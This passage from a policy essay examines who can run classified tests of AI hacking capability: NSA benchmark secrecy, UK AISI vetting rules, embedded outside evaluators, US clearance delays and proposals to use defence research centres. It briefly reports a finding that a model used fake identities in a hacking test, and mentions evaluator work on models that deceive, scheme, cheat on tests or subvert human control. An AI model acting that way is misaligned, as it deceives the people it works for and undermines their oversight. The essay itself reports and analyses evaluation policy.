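Zero Energy shows that a model can break into one well-defended imitation of a company, but not whether it could get into a military network or find a flaw the NSA is keeping secret. A supporter of the American approach could point to this limit, and it is a good reason to have a classified test as well. It does not explain why the United States stopped publishing unclassified ones. British officials with access to secrets helped design Zero Energy, and the institute could still publish the results.

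Secrecy does not keep a test difficult for longer, either. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy the first time the institute used it, before anyone could have trained on it. The NSA's benchmark could become too easy just as quickly. If every new model passed, the label "covered frontier model" would no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest, and the public would not find out.

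### Should the NSA set the standard and apply it?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard for covered models and to decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The Federation would add assessors from federally funded research centres but leave the final decision to cleared agencies.

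This somewhat overstates the director's formal power. Under the order, three departments develop the benchmark and threshold together, and the director must consult other officials before deciding on a model. But all of these officials work for the President, so consulting them is not a substitute for outside review. The NSA also probably has the most influence over a classified hacking test because it knows the most about the subject.

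Errors in such tests are easy to make. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores of two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, the firm's test of hacking against real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Chance might explain this, or the labels may describe what is difficult for people rather than for models. The explanation matters if someone uses the labels to set a threshold. Anyone who reads Irregular's results can raise the question, but only a few cleared officials could notice if the NSA's benchmark showed the same pattern.

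The best defence of the NSA is that very few organisations could do the job. A separate judge would need to know the same secret flaws and intelligence, and each additional person who knows them increases the risk of a leak. Budd wants CAISI's reports published, but he calls the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and critical to this work. The agency also already has cleared overseers, since the congressional intelligence committees can demand classified briefings.

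Defenders can add that a wrong designation by the director should do little harm, because the order does not let the NSA block a release and the developer can decline to hand over the model. This argument is less convincing after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June. Failing to designate a dangerous model could be worse, since it might reach the public without the extra review.

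The NSA's expertise is a good reason to let it write the secret questions and mark the answers, but someone else should still check the marking because experts make mistakes. Members of the intelligence committees can ask whether the agency followed its own rules, but they are unlikely to rerun the tests or notice a badly chosen threshold.

The NSA may also have a conflict of interest. It could use a powerful hacking model in its own operations. The review gives the government up to 30 days with such a model before trusted partners receive it, so the agency would have something to gain from designating a model as covered. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, which might prevent this conflict, but any such limits would presumably be in the framework that the administration has refused to release.

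The government could allow a partial check by publishing the names of covered models once they are on the market. Outsiders could then compare the NSA's decisions with the results from Irregular and UK AISI. Confirming the designation of a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would tell an adversary almost nothing new, but confirming it for a model close to the threshold would reveal more, and the agency might reasonably delay that announcement. If the NSA designated a model that did badly on every public test, cleared members of Congress could ask why. The model might have found one of the flaws the agency keeps secret.

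## The UK AI Security Institute: vetted civil servants and outside suppliers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which built Zero Energy, is part of Britain's science and technology department, not an intelligence agency. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. As a government body, it can sponsor its own staff for security clearances, while an outside evaluator has to wait until an agency needs its help.

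### Which jobs need a clearance

Successful candidates must pass a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the government's lowest level of screening. The institute also strongly prefers people eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check (CTC). Only some posts need the higher levels, Security Check (SC) or Developed Vetting (DV).

Candidates for these clearances usually need to have lived in Britain for some years, probably because vetting officers need a record to check. The AI Security Institute's careers page and job adverts give conflicting figures for how many years. The table compares the careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, with three adverts: *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed in August 2026; *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*; and one for a post where experience with evaluations is an advantage.

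| Source | Clearance | UK residence |
|---|---|---|
| Careers page | Varies; some posts need none | 2 years or more for CTC and SC; 10 or more for DV |
| Programme manager | SC required | 5 years for SC |
| Strategic awareness researcher | SC required, and willingness to undergo DV | At least 2 years for SC |
| Post where evaluation experience helps | SC preferred; DV possible | 2 years for SC; about 5 for DV |

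Most of these figures are qualified by "usually", "normally" or "typically", so there may be exceptions. But the differences are large for a foreign researcher. Someone who moved to Britain when the institute opened in November 2023 would have reached two years of residence in November 2025, but will not reach five until 2028 or ten until 2033.

The institute can hire almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor visas, so a foreign researcher can start immediately in a post that needs no vetting. But the programme manager on the team that tests hacking and autonomous behaviour must pass SC, so someone new to Britain would normally have to wait five years to take that job. Non-technical staff must also meet civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or the right to live in Britain permanently. An American who had just arrived could therefore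 join as an engineer but probably not as a policy adviser.

Clearances are only one obstacle to hiring. In 2024 the institute took its recruitment problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the people the institute wanted as among "the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields". The programme manager advert offers up to £145,000, of which £70,395 is a technical allowance. The government can use such allowances to attract an expert from abroad, but if the expert hasn't lived in the UK long enough, it would also have to waive the residence rule.

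### How secret information can shape a test

The AI Security Institute described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before changing its name in February 2025. The institute begins with a risk model, which sets out how a particular skill in an AI system could lead to real harm. A detailed risk model often requires "highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and about threat actors". In the long term, the institute aims to use these risk models to set thresholds, such as the level of skill that would remove a barrier for an attacker, and to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing them.

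Secret knowledge is therefore most useful for choosing which attacker to simulate and for setting the pass mark. Much of the work in between, such as writing the testing software or checking that an automated marker agrees with human experts, doesn't require it. In the cake example, one cleared official could decide that the oven door matters, while uncleared colleagues build a system that asks the chatbot hundreds of questions about sponge cake.

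The institute's internal rules would suit such a division. Under these rules, the institute splits staff into groups with different access, each with a list of named members who need to know. It also assigns code names to each main AI company and each pre-release test. The rules protect developers' trade secrets as well as dangerous findings. They are separate from clearances, so passing DV does not put anyone on a list.

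The institute listed chemical, biological and cyber misuse as priority risks. It did not list nuclear weapons, so it avoids the subject where secrecy most limits what uncleared staff can do.

Other parts of government supply some of the expertise. The hacking team works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and with partners in the British and American governments. The intelligence agencies also follow threats involving AI. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes reports that the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. Outsiders can't see how much of this knowledge is used in the institute's tests.

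### What outside experts and suppliers need to know

A supplier may need to know little about the evaluation it supports. SpecterOps, the security firm that helped build Zero Energy, had to understand the network's layout and defences. Many of those defences follow published advice, so an uncleared specialist could probably have done much of the same work. SpecterOps did not need to know which companies' models would attack the network, when they would do so or how well they did. The institute uses code names partly to keep such details within the testing team.

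Outsiders can also improve a test before anyone runs it. Before a model arrives, the institute writes down its methods, scoring rules and the format of its results, and external advisers comment on the plans. An adviser can point out a badly worded question or a weak comparison without seeing the intelligence behind the threat model.

Some outsiders work inside the institute, on secondment or under consulting contracts. For tests that draw on secret information, this may work better than buying a finished product, because the experts can work on the institute's systems under its access rules. But a short contract leaves little time to get a clearance.

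Some British organisations outside the civil service also have posts that need high clearances. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post that required eligibility for DV. If the residence guideline applied, candidates would need to have lived in Britain for ten years. The salary was between £45,505 and £51,465, while most offers for the programme manager's job at UK AISI start at £65,000 or more. The jobs may differ in seniority, but an employer paying the lower salary could easily lose a vetted researcher to the government.

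### What the institute withholds

UK AISI doesn't reveal its full testing methods to developers. It also wants developers to give "non-logging guarantees", promises not to record the questions it sends to a model, so that those questions stay out of the model's training data.

The institute gives developers information they can use to fix their models. For example, it can describe an attack that got past a model's safeguards. Findings that touch on national security are harder to share, because the details could expose what the government knows about an attacker. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute was still developing its approach to disclosing such findings.

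For everyone else, the institute publishes reports, such as the one on Zero Energy, and has released Inspect, the software it uses to run its evaluations. An outside evaluator can run its own questions in Inspect without learning any of the institute's, so the institute can share the software without disclosing its threat information.

But the institute still chooses what to publish. Readers of a detailed report on one test learn nothing about the tests that remain secret, and the models may have done worse on those. To find out whether the published results are misleading, someone independent of the institute, with the right clearances, would have to compare them with the unpublished ones.

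### Testing with the United States

UK AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and began joint testing while both were still called safety institutes. They continued after the changes of name and government, and in July 2026 they published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Two governments can do much of this work without exchanging secrets, because each can ask the same model its own classified questions on its own systems, then tell the other only whether the result was worrying.

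Sharing the questions themselves is harder. A British DV clearance is not enough for access to American classified material, because a US agency must also decide that the person needs to know it. A vetted British tester may therefore be able to discuss an attacker with colleagues in London but not read an American file on the same attacker. The two governments can agree to share particular material, but this requires a separate decision.

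### The dispute over access in 2026

Even the highest security clearance gave British officials no advantage when the United States restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, because the restriction was based on nationality. The Commerce Department's export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own employees overseas, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. The prime minister's office lobbied for an exemption.

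In early September Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.1 available to a set of American organisations but not to UK AISI. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

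Anthropic had not explained why it left the institute out. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that UK AISI had earlier found that Mythos 5 used fake identities in a hacking test, though Anthropic had not linked its decision to that finding. The White House request is a better explanation, because it also covered OpenAI.

A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's unbroken record of testing Anthropic's models until that month. The official may have meant only models released since the June executive order on hacking tests, or only that the United States went first.

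Neither of the official's reasons involves classification, and there is good evidence that the model, Mythos 5.1, was not classified. Anthropic gave METR, an American non-profit, ten business days to test it before release through an API, which sends questions to the company's servers and returns the answers (METR, 2026). Anthropic could not have given an outside evaluator this kind of access to a classified model.

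Classification may have played an indirect part. The American tests that Britain had to wait for may have included the NSA's classified benchmark, and if so, British officials might not have been allowed to see the results. This would have limited what Britain could learn from the American review, but it was not a reason to keep the model from British testers.

METR's work did not replace the tests that UK AISI missed. METR assessed how well the model could do AI research, while UK AISI would probably have tested its hacking skills, for which the institute has its own practice networks. METR also relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

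The American policy made some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives whoever has it first a chance to repair their own systems or attack someone else's. But British organisations use much of the same software, so they needed time to make repairs too. A late start also limits what testers can find. UK AISI has estimated that its quickest automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that its most thorough tests can take several weeks. If an American review took up most of the time before release, the institute could run only the quick tests.

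The White House reversed its decision in October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and writes that it restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By November the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

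UK AISI tests American models because their developers agree to it, and in September a request from the White House was enough to interrupt that testing. More clearances would not have prevented the loss of access, and nobody at the institute needed a new clearance to get it back.

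## How clearance rules reduce the number of available evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These "embedded" evaluators can see unreleased models, internal records and test results that outsiders rarely saw before. But working inside these companies does not entitle them to classified threat information, which only the government can share.

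### What embedded evaluators can see

METR appears to have the deepest access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have "employee-like" access, which the company compares to that of bank examiners working inside a large bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories.

These terms are new. Anthropic could still have blocked publication when METR staff reviewed its August 2026 assessment of misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company did not remove anything.

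OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four groups. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), these groups can get source code, training data, monitoring records and unfinished models, depending on the task.

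| Evaluator | Host | Main subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; no company veto |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months; two public reports |
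| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Nearly all of this work concerns whether a model deceives people, cheats on tests or escapes control, and an evaluator can study those questions without classified information about terrorist groups' capabilities. Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 likewise covered deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Clearance rules therefore restrict little of what the best-known evaluators do now.

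Clearance rules matter more for weapons and hacking evaluations because fewer groups do them. SecureBio, which wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, also evaluates models for Anthropic, and Irregular tests models' hacking skills. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5's offensive hacking and its ability to plan laboratory work. If the government required clearances for tests like these, the already small group of available evaluators would shrink.

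New funding should increase the overall supply of evaluators, but it cannot buy them security clearances. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, or 40 times the budget of the US government's own testing centre.

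### The steps before an evaluator can see a secret

The first restriction is citizenship. As a rule, only US citizens can hold an American clearance, and the exceptions for foreigners with rare skills are narrow. AI companies and evaluators recruit worldwide, so this rule can exclude a large part of a team. There appear to be no published figures on how many employees of METR, Apollo Research or similar groups are US citizens, or how many already hold clearances.

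The evaluator then needs a sponsor, which can be a government agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance.

The background investigation comes next and covers areas including foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal records. Officials then decide whether the person is eligible, a step called adjudication. Some researchers who would pass may still refuse to apply, because they dislike the questions or do not want to report their foreign travel for years afterwards.

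The organisation also needs its own facility clearance, which requires certain senior managers, including its head and the person in charge of security, to hold personal clearances. A non-profit with ten cleared scientists could still fail this step because its director is a foreign citizen. It could appoint a new director, but that is a large change to make for one contract.

Small evaluators would also have to improve their security. Hurel and colleagues include stolen credentials among seven security risks of outside testing. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through a connection that staff had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR (2026) believes that attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. It treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

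METR's candour is reassuring, and such attacks could not easily reach the isolated systems that would hold classified files. But an organisation of a few dozen people would need someone to run those systems, train staff and deal with inspectors. A large defence contractor can spread the cost of that work over hundreds of projects, while an evaluator might have only one project to cover it.

Foreign ownership is another obstacle. Before granting a facility clearance, the government examines whether foreign interests could influence the organisation through shares, loans, income or board seats. Non-profits have no shareholders, but they may have foreign donors and directors. Accenture has its headquarters in Ireland, so a Faculty team would face this review however skilled it was.

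Foreign influence does not always disqualify an organisation. If the foreign stake is small, a formal promise to exclude the foreign owner from classified work may be enough. If foreigners control the company, they may have to give cleared Americans most of their authority over the classified business. That can make sense for a company with a steady flow of government contracts, but it makes much less sense for a small evaluator that wants to run one test.

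The evaluator also needs a secure room and an approved computer system. The easiest solution is to borrow them from an agency, because an organisation whose staff see classified information only in a government building does not need permission to store it. But the agency then controls when the evaluators can work, and they may have to wait for approval to bring in their own software.

The last filter is the restriction on what evaluators can publish after the test. Contractors normally need approval before they publish anything about a classified contract, including its unclassified parts. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit their writing on related subjects for review, even after they leave the job.

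Private agreements also restrict publication, but evaluators have negotiated some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce accepted a stricter term that bars it from publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can still tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

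These protections let evaluators disagree with a company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers know that Anthropic had the right to redact the review and that METR could disclose whether it did. After a classified test, an evaluator might not even be allowed to say that officials had removed something important.

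A clearance also makes an evaluator dependent on the agency that sponsors it. Anthropic writes that evaluators need independence and should not hold equity in the company they assess. A cleared evaluator might meet that standard and still hesitate to criticise its sponsor, because the agency could end the contract and the evaluator would lose its access to classified information.

### How long clearances take

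The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most federal background investigations. Estimates of how long it takes range from under two months to eight months because they cover different parts of the process.

| What the figure covers | Period | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, fastest 90% of cases | January to March 2026 | 44 days | 57 days |
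| Whole process, including some jobs without access to secrets | October to December 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
| Whole process for contractors' staff, fastest 90% of cases | October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Contractors' staff, average of all cases | Newest figures, 2026 | 176 days for investigation and adjudication | 243 days for the whole process |

The Performance Accountability Council (PAC), the government body that oversees vetting reform, reports the shortest times. Its *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* presents them as the fastest in over a decade. But an evaluator cannot start work when the investigation ends, because someone still has to decide whether to grant the clearance.

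The figures in the second row come from *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers on a recruitment site. The last two rows fit evaluators best, because evaluators' staff would normally apply as contractors. ClearanceJobs (2026), a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reported times for the fastest 90% of cases. It later published the 243-day average, which also includes the slowest 10%, so the rise from 227 to 243 days does not show that the process got slower. In the newest figures for Top Secret, investigation takes 97 days and adjudication 126, which leaves about 20 days for other steps.

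All these numbers may be inaccurate. In December 2025 Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that 86% of the timeliness statistics it analysed were inaccurate, and a third of them were off by at least 20%. Those statistics dated from 2024, and DCSA says it has since corrected its method, according to *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*. If the current average were off by 20%, the true figure would be roughly 200 to 300 days, which would not change the conclusion for evaluators.

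GAO found that initial Top Secret clearances took increasingly long between 2022 and 2025, but DCSA has cut its backlog by 56% since January 2025, to about 117,000 cases, according to PAC's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. ExecutiveGov reported that the agency averaged 135 days for Top Secret clearances in 2020, down from 305 the year before. Those older averages may not cover the same cases, but they suggest that clearances can take less than eight months.

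Government testers also have to wait for clearances. In September 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA, which helps run the classified hacking review, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Reserving a test for government staff therefore does not guarantee that enough people will be ready to run it.

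### Why clearances must come before the model

Suppose a developer hands over a model on January 4, 2027 for the government's 30-day hacking review, which runs until February 3. If an evaluator's employee enters the Top Secret clearance process the same day and waits the average 243 days, they will get an answer on September 4, seven months after the review period ends.

That employee would have had to apply by May 6, 2026, to be ready on January 4. The order that created the review is dated June 2, so even someone who applied that day would probably not be ready for a model that arrived seven months later.

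Embedded evaluators would have the same problem if their work suddenly required a clearance. The average wait for a clearance is nearly six times as long as Transluce's pilot and twice as long as Apollo's. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and OpenAI can decide how quickly to finish that check. Transluce announced the pilot on November 13 and expected to begin in early December.

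The delay matters much less if an evaluator has to wait only once. A clearance can last for years, so a person who already has one can test many models as they arrive. But agencies may sponsor people only for work that needs doing. A standing contract could solve this, because the government expects to review hacking models repeatedly and will need testers for them, even before it knows which models they will test.

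### An evaluator with 40 technical staff

The number of technical staff an evaluator can get cleared depends on how many are citizens, how many of those citizens are willing to apply, and how many applicants the government approves. Not all of the cleared staff will know about weapons or hacking.

Every percentage below is an assumption, because no suitable figures on evaluators seem to exist. The results are rounded.

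| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| US citizens | 40%: 16 people | 60%: 24 people | 80%: 32 people |
| Willing to apply | 25%: 4 people | 50%: 12 people | 75%: 24 people |
| Approved | 80%: 3 people | 90%: 11 people | 95%: 23 people |
| Know the subject | 25%: 1 person | 25%: 3 people | 25%: 6 people |

In the middle case, the evaluator loses almost three-quarters of its technical staff before any screening for expertise, and three suitable people remain. In the low case, only one remains, and that person would have no cleared colleague to check the work.

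Willingness affects the result most, since it varies threefold between the low and high cases, while approval has little effect. An evaluator could replace the first two guesses with real numbers in an afternoon by asking its staff. The government would learn far more from a survey of several evaluators than from another estimate of processing times.

The last row could be too pessimistic. Specialists in hacking or weapons may have worked for the military or a national laboratory, so they may be more likely than their colleagues to be citizens and to accept vetting. Some may already hold clearances. At a group like SecureBio, which focuses on biology, the share who know the subject could also be much higher than 25%.

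However, the table assumes the organisation has a sponsor and a facility clearance. Without them, an evaluator with 23 eligible people would have no more access to classified information than one with three.

### Ways to get more cleared evaluators

The government could make clearances faster. DCSA is using AI to take some background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The AI makes many small decisions and then gives the results to a human. Faster investigations would help, but investigation is no longer the longest step. If DCSA cut the average Top Secret investigation from 97 days to zero and changed nothing else, the process would still take 146 days, nearly five times the 30-day window.

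Faster adjudication would save more time but also carry more risk, because adjudicators are there to identify the few applicants who should not see secrets. A mistake could expose an intelligence source, so officials have good reason not to schedule their decisions around AI companies' release dates.

Another option is to let people start before the process ends. Preliminary determinations took an average of 23 days for high-risk jobs and 8 days for moderate-risk ones in early 2026, according to *DCSA Processing Times*. These let most people begin work, but they don't grant access to classified information. Agencies can also grant interim clearances, though these may not cover the most sensitive material. Even if a 23-day determination gave full access, an evaluator who applied when the model arrived would have only a week left to test it.

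Evaluators could instead hire people who already have clearances. ExecutiveGov reported that in 2020 the Defense Department was continuously checking about 455,000 clearance holders in industry. Transferring a vetted hire within the department has taken one day on average, though transfers elsewhere may not be as fast. Few of these people will know how to evaluate an AI model, but an evaluator could teach a cleared hacking specialist to use its software in much less than eight months. Evaluators would have to compete for these hires with agencies and defence contractors, which already have secure rooms and contracts.

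Clearing only a few people in each organisation would cost less. METR and Apollo Research already work this way inside AI companies, with teams of six. Most staff could build software and write unclassified questions while the cleared group applied the secret scoring. In the middle case above, three suitable people would be enough to start.

The split would be awkward. In the cake example, a cleared employee knows that the rival bakers keep opening the oven door too soon. If she asks her uncleared colleagues to write 50 more questions about oven doors, they can guess why. She could ask for 50 questions on each of the five causes and use only those about oven doors, but her colleagues would do five times the work.

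A small group is also easily disrupted by departures. If each of three cleared specialists has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 49% chance that at least one will leave. A replacement without a clearance would take about eight months to become useful. An agency would therefore do better to clear five or six people, if the evaluator has that many.

The Trump administration has proposed a different source of people, an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. In NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the President told officials to begin setting it up. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring policy, leads the work with Homeland Security. Their October 3, 2026, deadline was to "initiate efforts", so they could meet it without recruiting anyone.

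A reserve could remove two of the biggest obstacles. The government would have its own reason to sponsor each member, and members could work in government rooms without their usual employers needing a facility clearance. If agencies cleared members when they joined, the members could also be ready when a model arrived. But the memorandum does not guarantee clearances, and it defines the reserve's job broadly as helping with "AI national security issues", so officials could use the reserve only to help the military adopt AI and never to test models for misuse.

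The reserve would also supply individual testers rather than outside evaluation organizations. A METR employee called up by the reserve would see classified information for a government task and could not use it later at METR. The agency would choose the question and control the findings. This would still be useful, since a good tester can catch mistakes inside an agency as well as outside it. For reserve members to keep some of the independence that evaluators have won from AI companies, the government would have to let them say publicly when they had tested a model and whether officials had withheld anything that mattered to their conclusions.

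## Cleared contractors: research centres, national laboratories and companies

Contractors that already do classified work avoid most of the delays that outside evaluators face. They have cleared staff, secure rooms and approved computers, and they work with an agency that regularly needs them to see classified information. The US government could pay them to test AI models and already pays some of them to help.

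A security clearance helps a contractor only with access to classified information. Whether outsourcing to the contractor would work also depends on whether it has the AI skill, is independent of both the developers whose models it tests and the agency that pays it, and can publish what it finds.

### The proposal to use defence research centres

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) work mainly for one US agency under long-term agreements, but universities, non-profits or companies run them. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a report for Congress, lists 41 centers, including 16 sponsored by the Energy Department and 10 by the Defense Department. FFRDCs are exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring, so they can recruit more freely than agencies can.

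The federal purchasing rule *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* gives these centres more access to sensitive government and company data than ordinary contractors get. In return, they must be objective, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. They are not supposed to use their access to compete with private companies. These terms suit AI testing, since a developer would hesitate to give an unreleased model to a possible competitor.

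On October 9, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu to give four of these centres a role in the classified hacking review under Executive Order 14409. MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon University each run one of the four.

The full plan appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Government agencies would still write the classified benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign the test to a centre, and the developer would give the centre access directly. The centre's staff would run the benchmark on isolated computers and keep complete logs. In a classified report, they would state for each standard whether the model exceeded the threshold, did not exceed it,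 or gave an unclear result. The NSA's director would then decide whether to designate the model as covered.

Liu mainly wants to separate setting the standard from applying it. Developers cannot see the benchmark or check that every company faces the same test, so the plan might also encourage them to volunteer. The centres already do classified work on hacking and machine learning, and Liu doubts that CAISI has enough staff to test models within the order's 30 days.

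Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Defense Department use at its research centres. Liu calls this estimate hypothetical because the department does not publish how it divides staff-years among the centres.

The plan sets aside 20 to 30 of those staff-years for running 15 to 30 evaluations a year. That is about one staff-year per model, so finishing an evaluation in 30 days would take a team of 12 to 16. If costs rise in proportion to the number of models, each evaluation would cost about $1.3 million to $1.7 million, excluding first-year setup. This is a small expense for the government, but even the lowest annual figure is twice CAISI's whole budget.

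The government could instead give CAISI the money. Liu replies that attempts to expand CAISI's budget have failed so far, and that the order keeps authority with national security agencies, while CAISI is not one. The second objection is weaker, because CAISI's agreements with developers already support testing in classified environments, and a centre that only reports to the NSA's director would not need any authority of its own.

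### Whether the centres have a stake in the outcome

Liu argues that the centres "hold no stake" in whether the government designates a model, because their money comes from their sponsors, not AI developers. Readers can check this against the spending figures for the 2025 financial year in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026).

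| Centre | Run by | Sponsor | R&D spending | Paid for by business | Paid for by the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $1,504 million | Less than 0.01% | 86% |
| Center for Communications and Computing | IDA | NSA | $89 million | None | 100% |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $1,504 million | 0.3% | 94% |
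| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $157 million | None | 90% |

The figures support Liu's claim about developers. Even if all of Lincoln Laboratory's funding from businesses came from AI companies, losing it would hardly affect the laboratory.

The centres' parent organisations could have conflicts of interest. Gallo notes that the ban on competing with private companies applies to the centres but not to their parents. A university that runs a centre could therefore accept research money from an AI developer while the centre tests that developer's models. The government could deal with this by asking the parents to disclose such income.

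Independence from the government is a much bigger problem. The NSA sponsors IDA's centre, so under Liu's plan the centre could be checking how its sponsor's benchmark works in practice. The NSA would also decide whether to renew the centre's agreement, which lasts five years at most. The other three are a little more independent, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for most of their work.

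Liu presents the centres' existing relationships with these agencies as an advantage, and they do help with speed. But a centre that had helped the NSA write the benchmark would be a poor choice to check it, so the Defense Department would have to know who had worked on what before it assigned a test.

MITRE also runs a smaller cybersecurity centre for NIST. This centre would be more independent of the NSA than any of the four that Liu names. It spent $29.6 million on R&D in 2025, all of it federal money, so it would have to grow by at least two-thirds to take on Liu's programme. It would also need enough staff with the right clearances.

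Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that GAO has mainly criticised their management and cost, and that these do not greatly affect the quality of their work. But Gallo describes a 2022 GAO finding that the Pentagon office responsible for the programme did not receive yearly information on its centres' performance. Without that information, the office would struggle to tell whether quality had suffered.

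The plan also does little for the public, because the centre's report would go to its sponsor and nobody outside would learn whether the NSA's director had followed it. The government could publish a yearly count of the times the director disagreed with a centre's conclusion. With 15 to 30 models a year, that count would show whether the assessors had any influence while revealing almost nothing about the benchmark.

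### The proposal for a national AI laboratory

Another proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would have the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC. The laboratory would develop ways to measure AI models, evaluate new models and look for security risks in American and foreign ones. Much of this work would not require classified information, but some staff might need clearances, for example to check whether a model could leak particular classified data.

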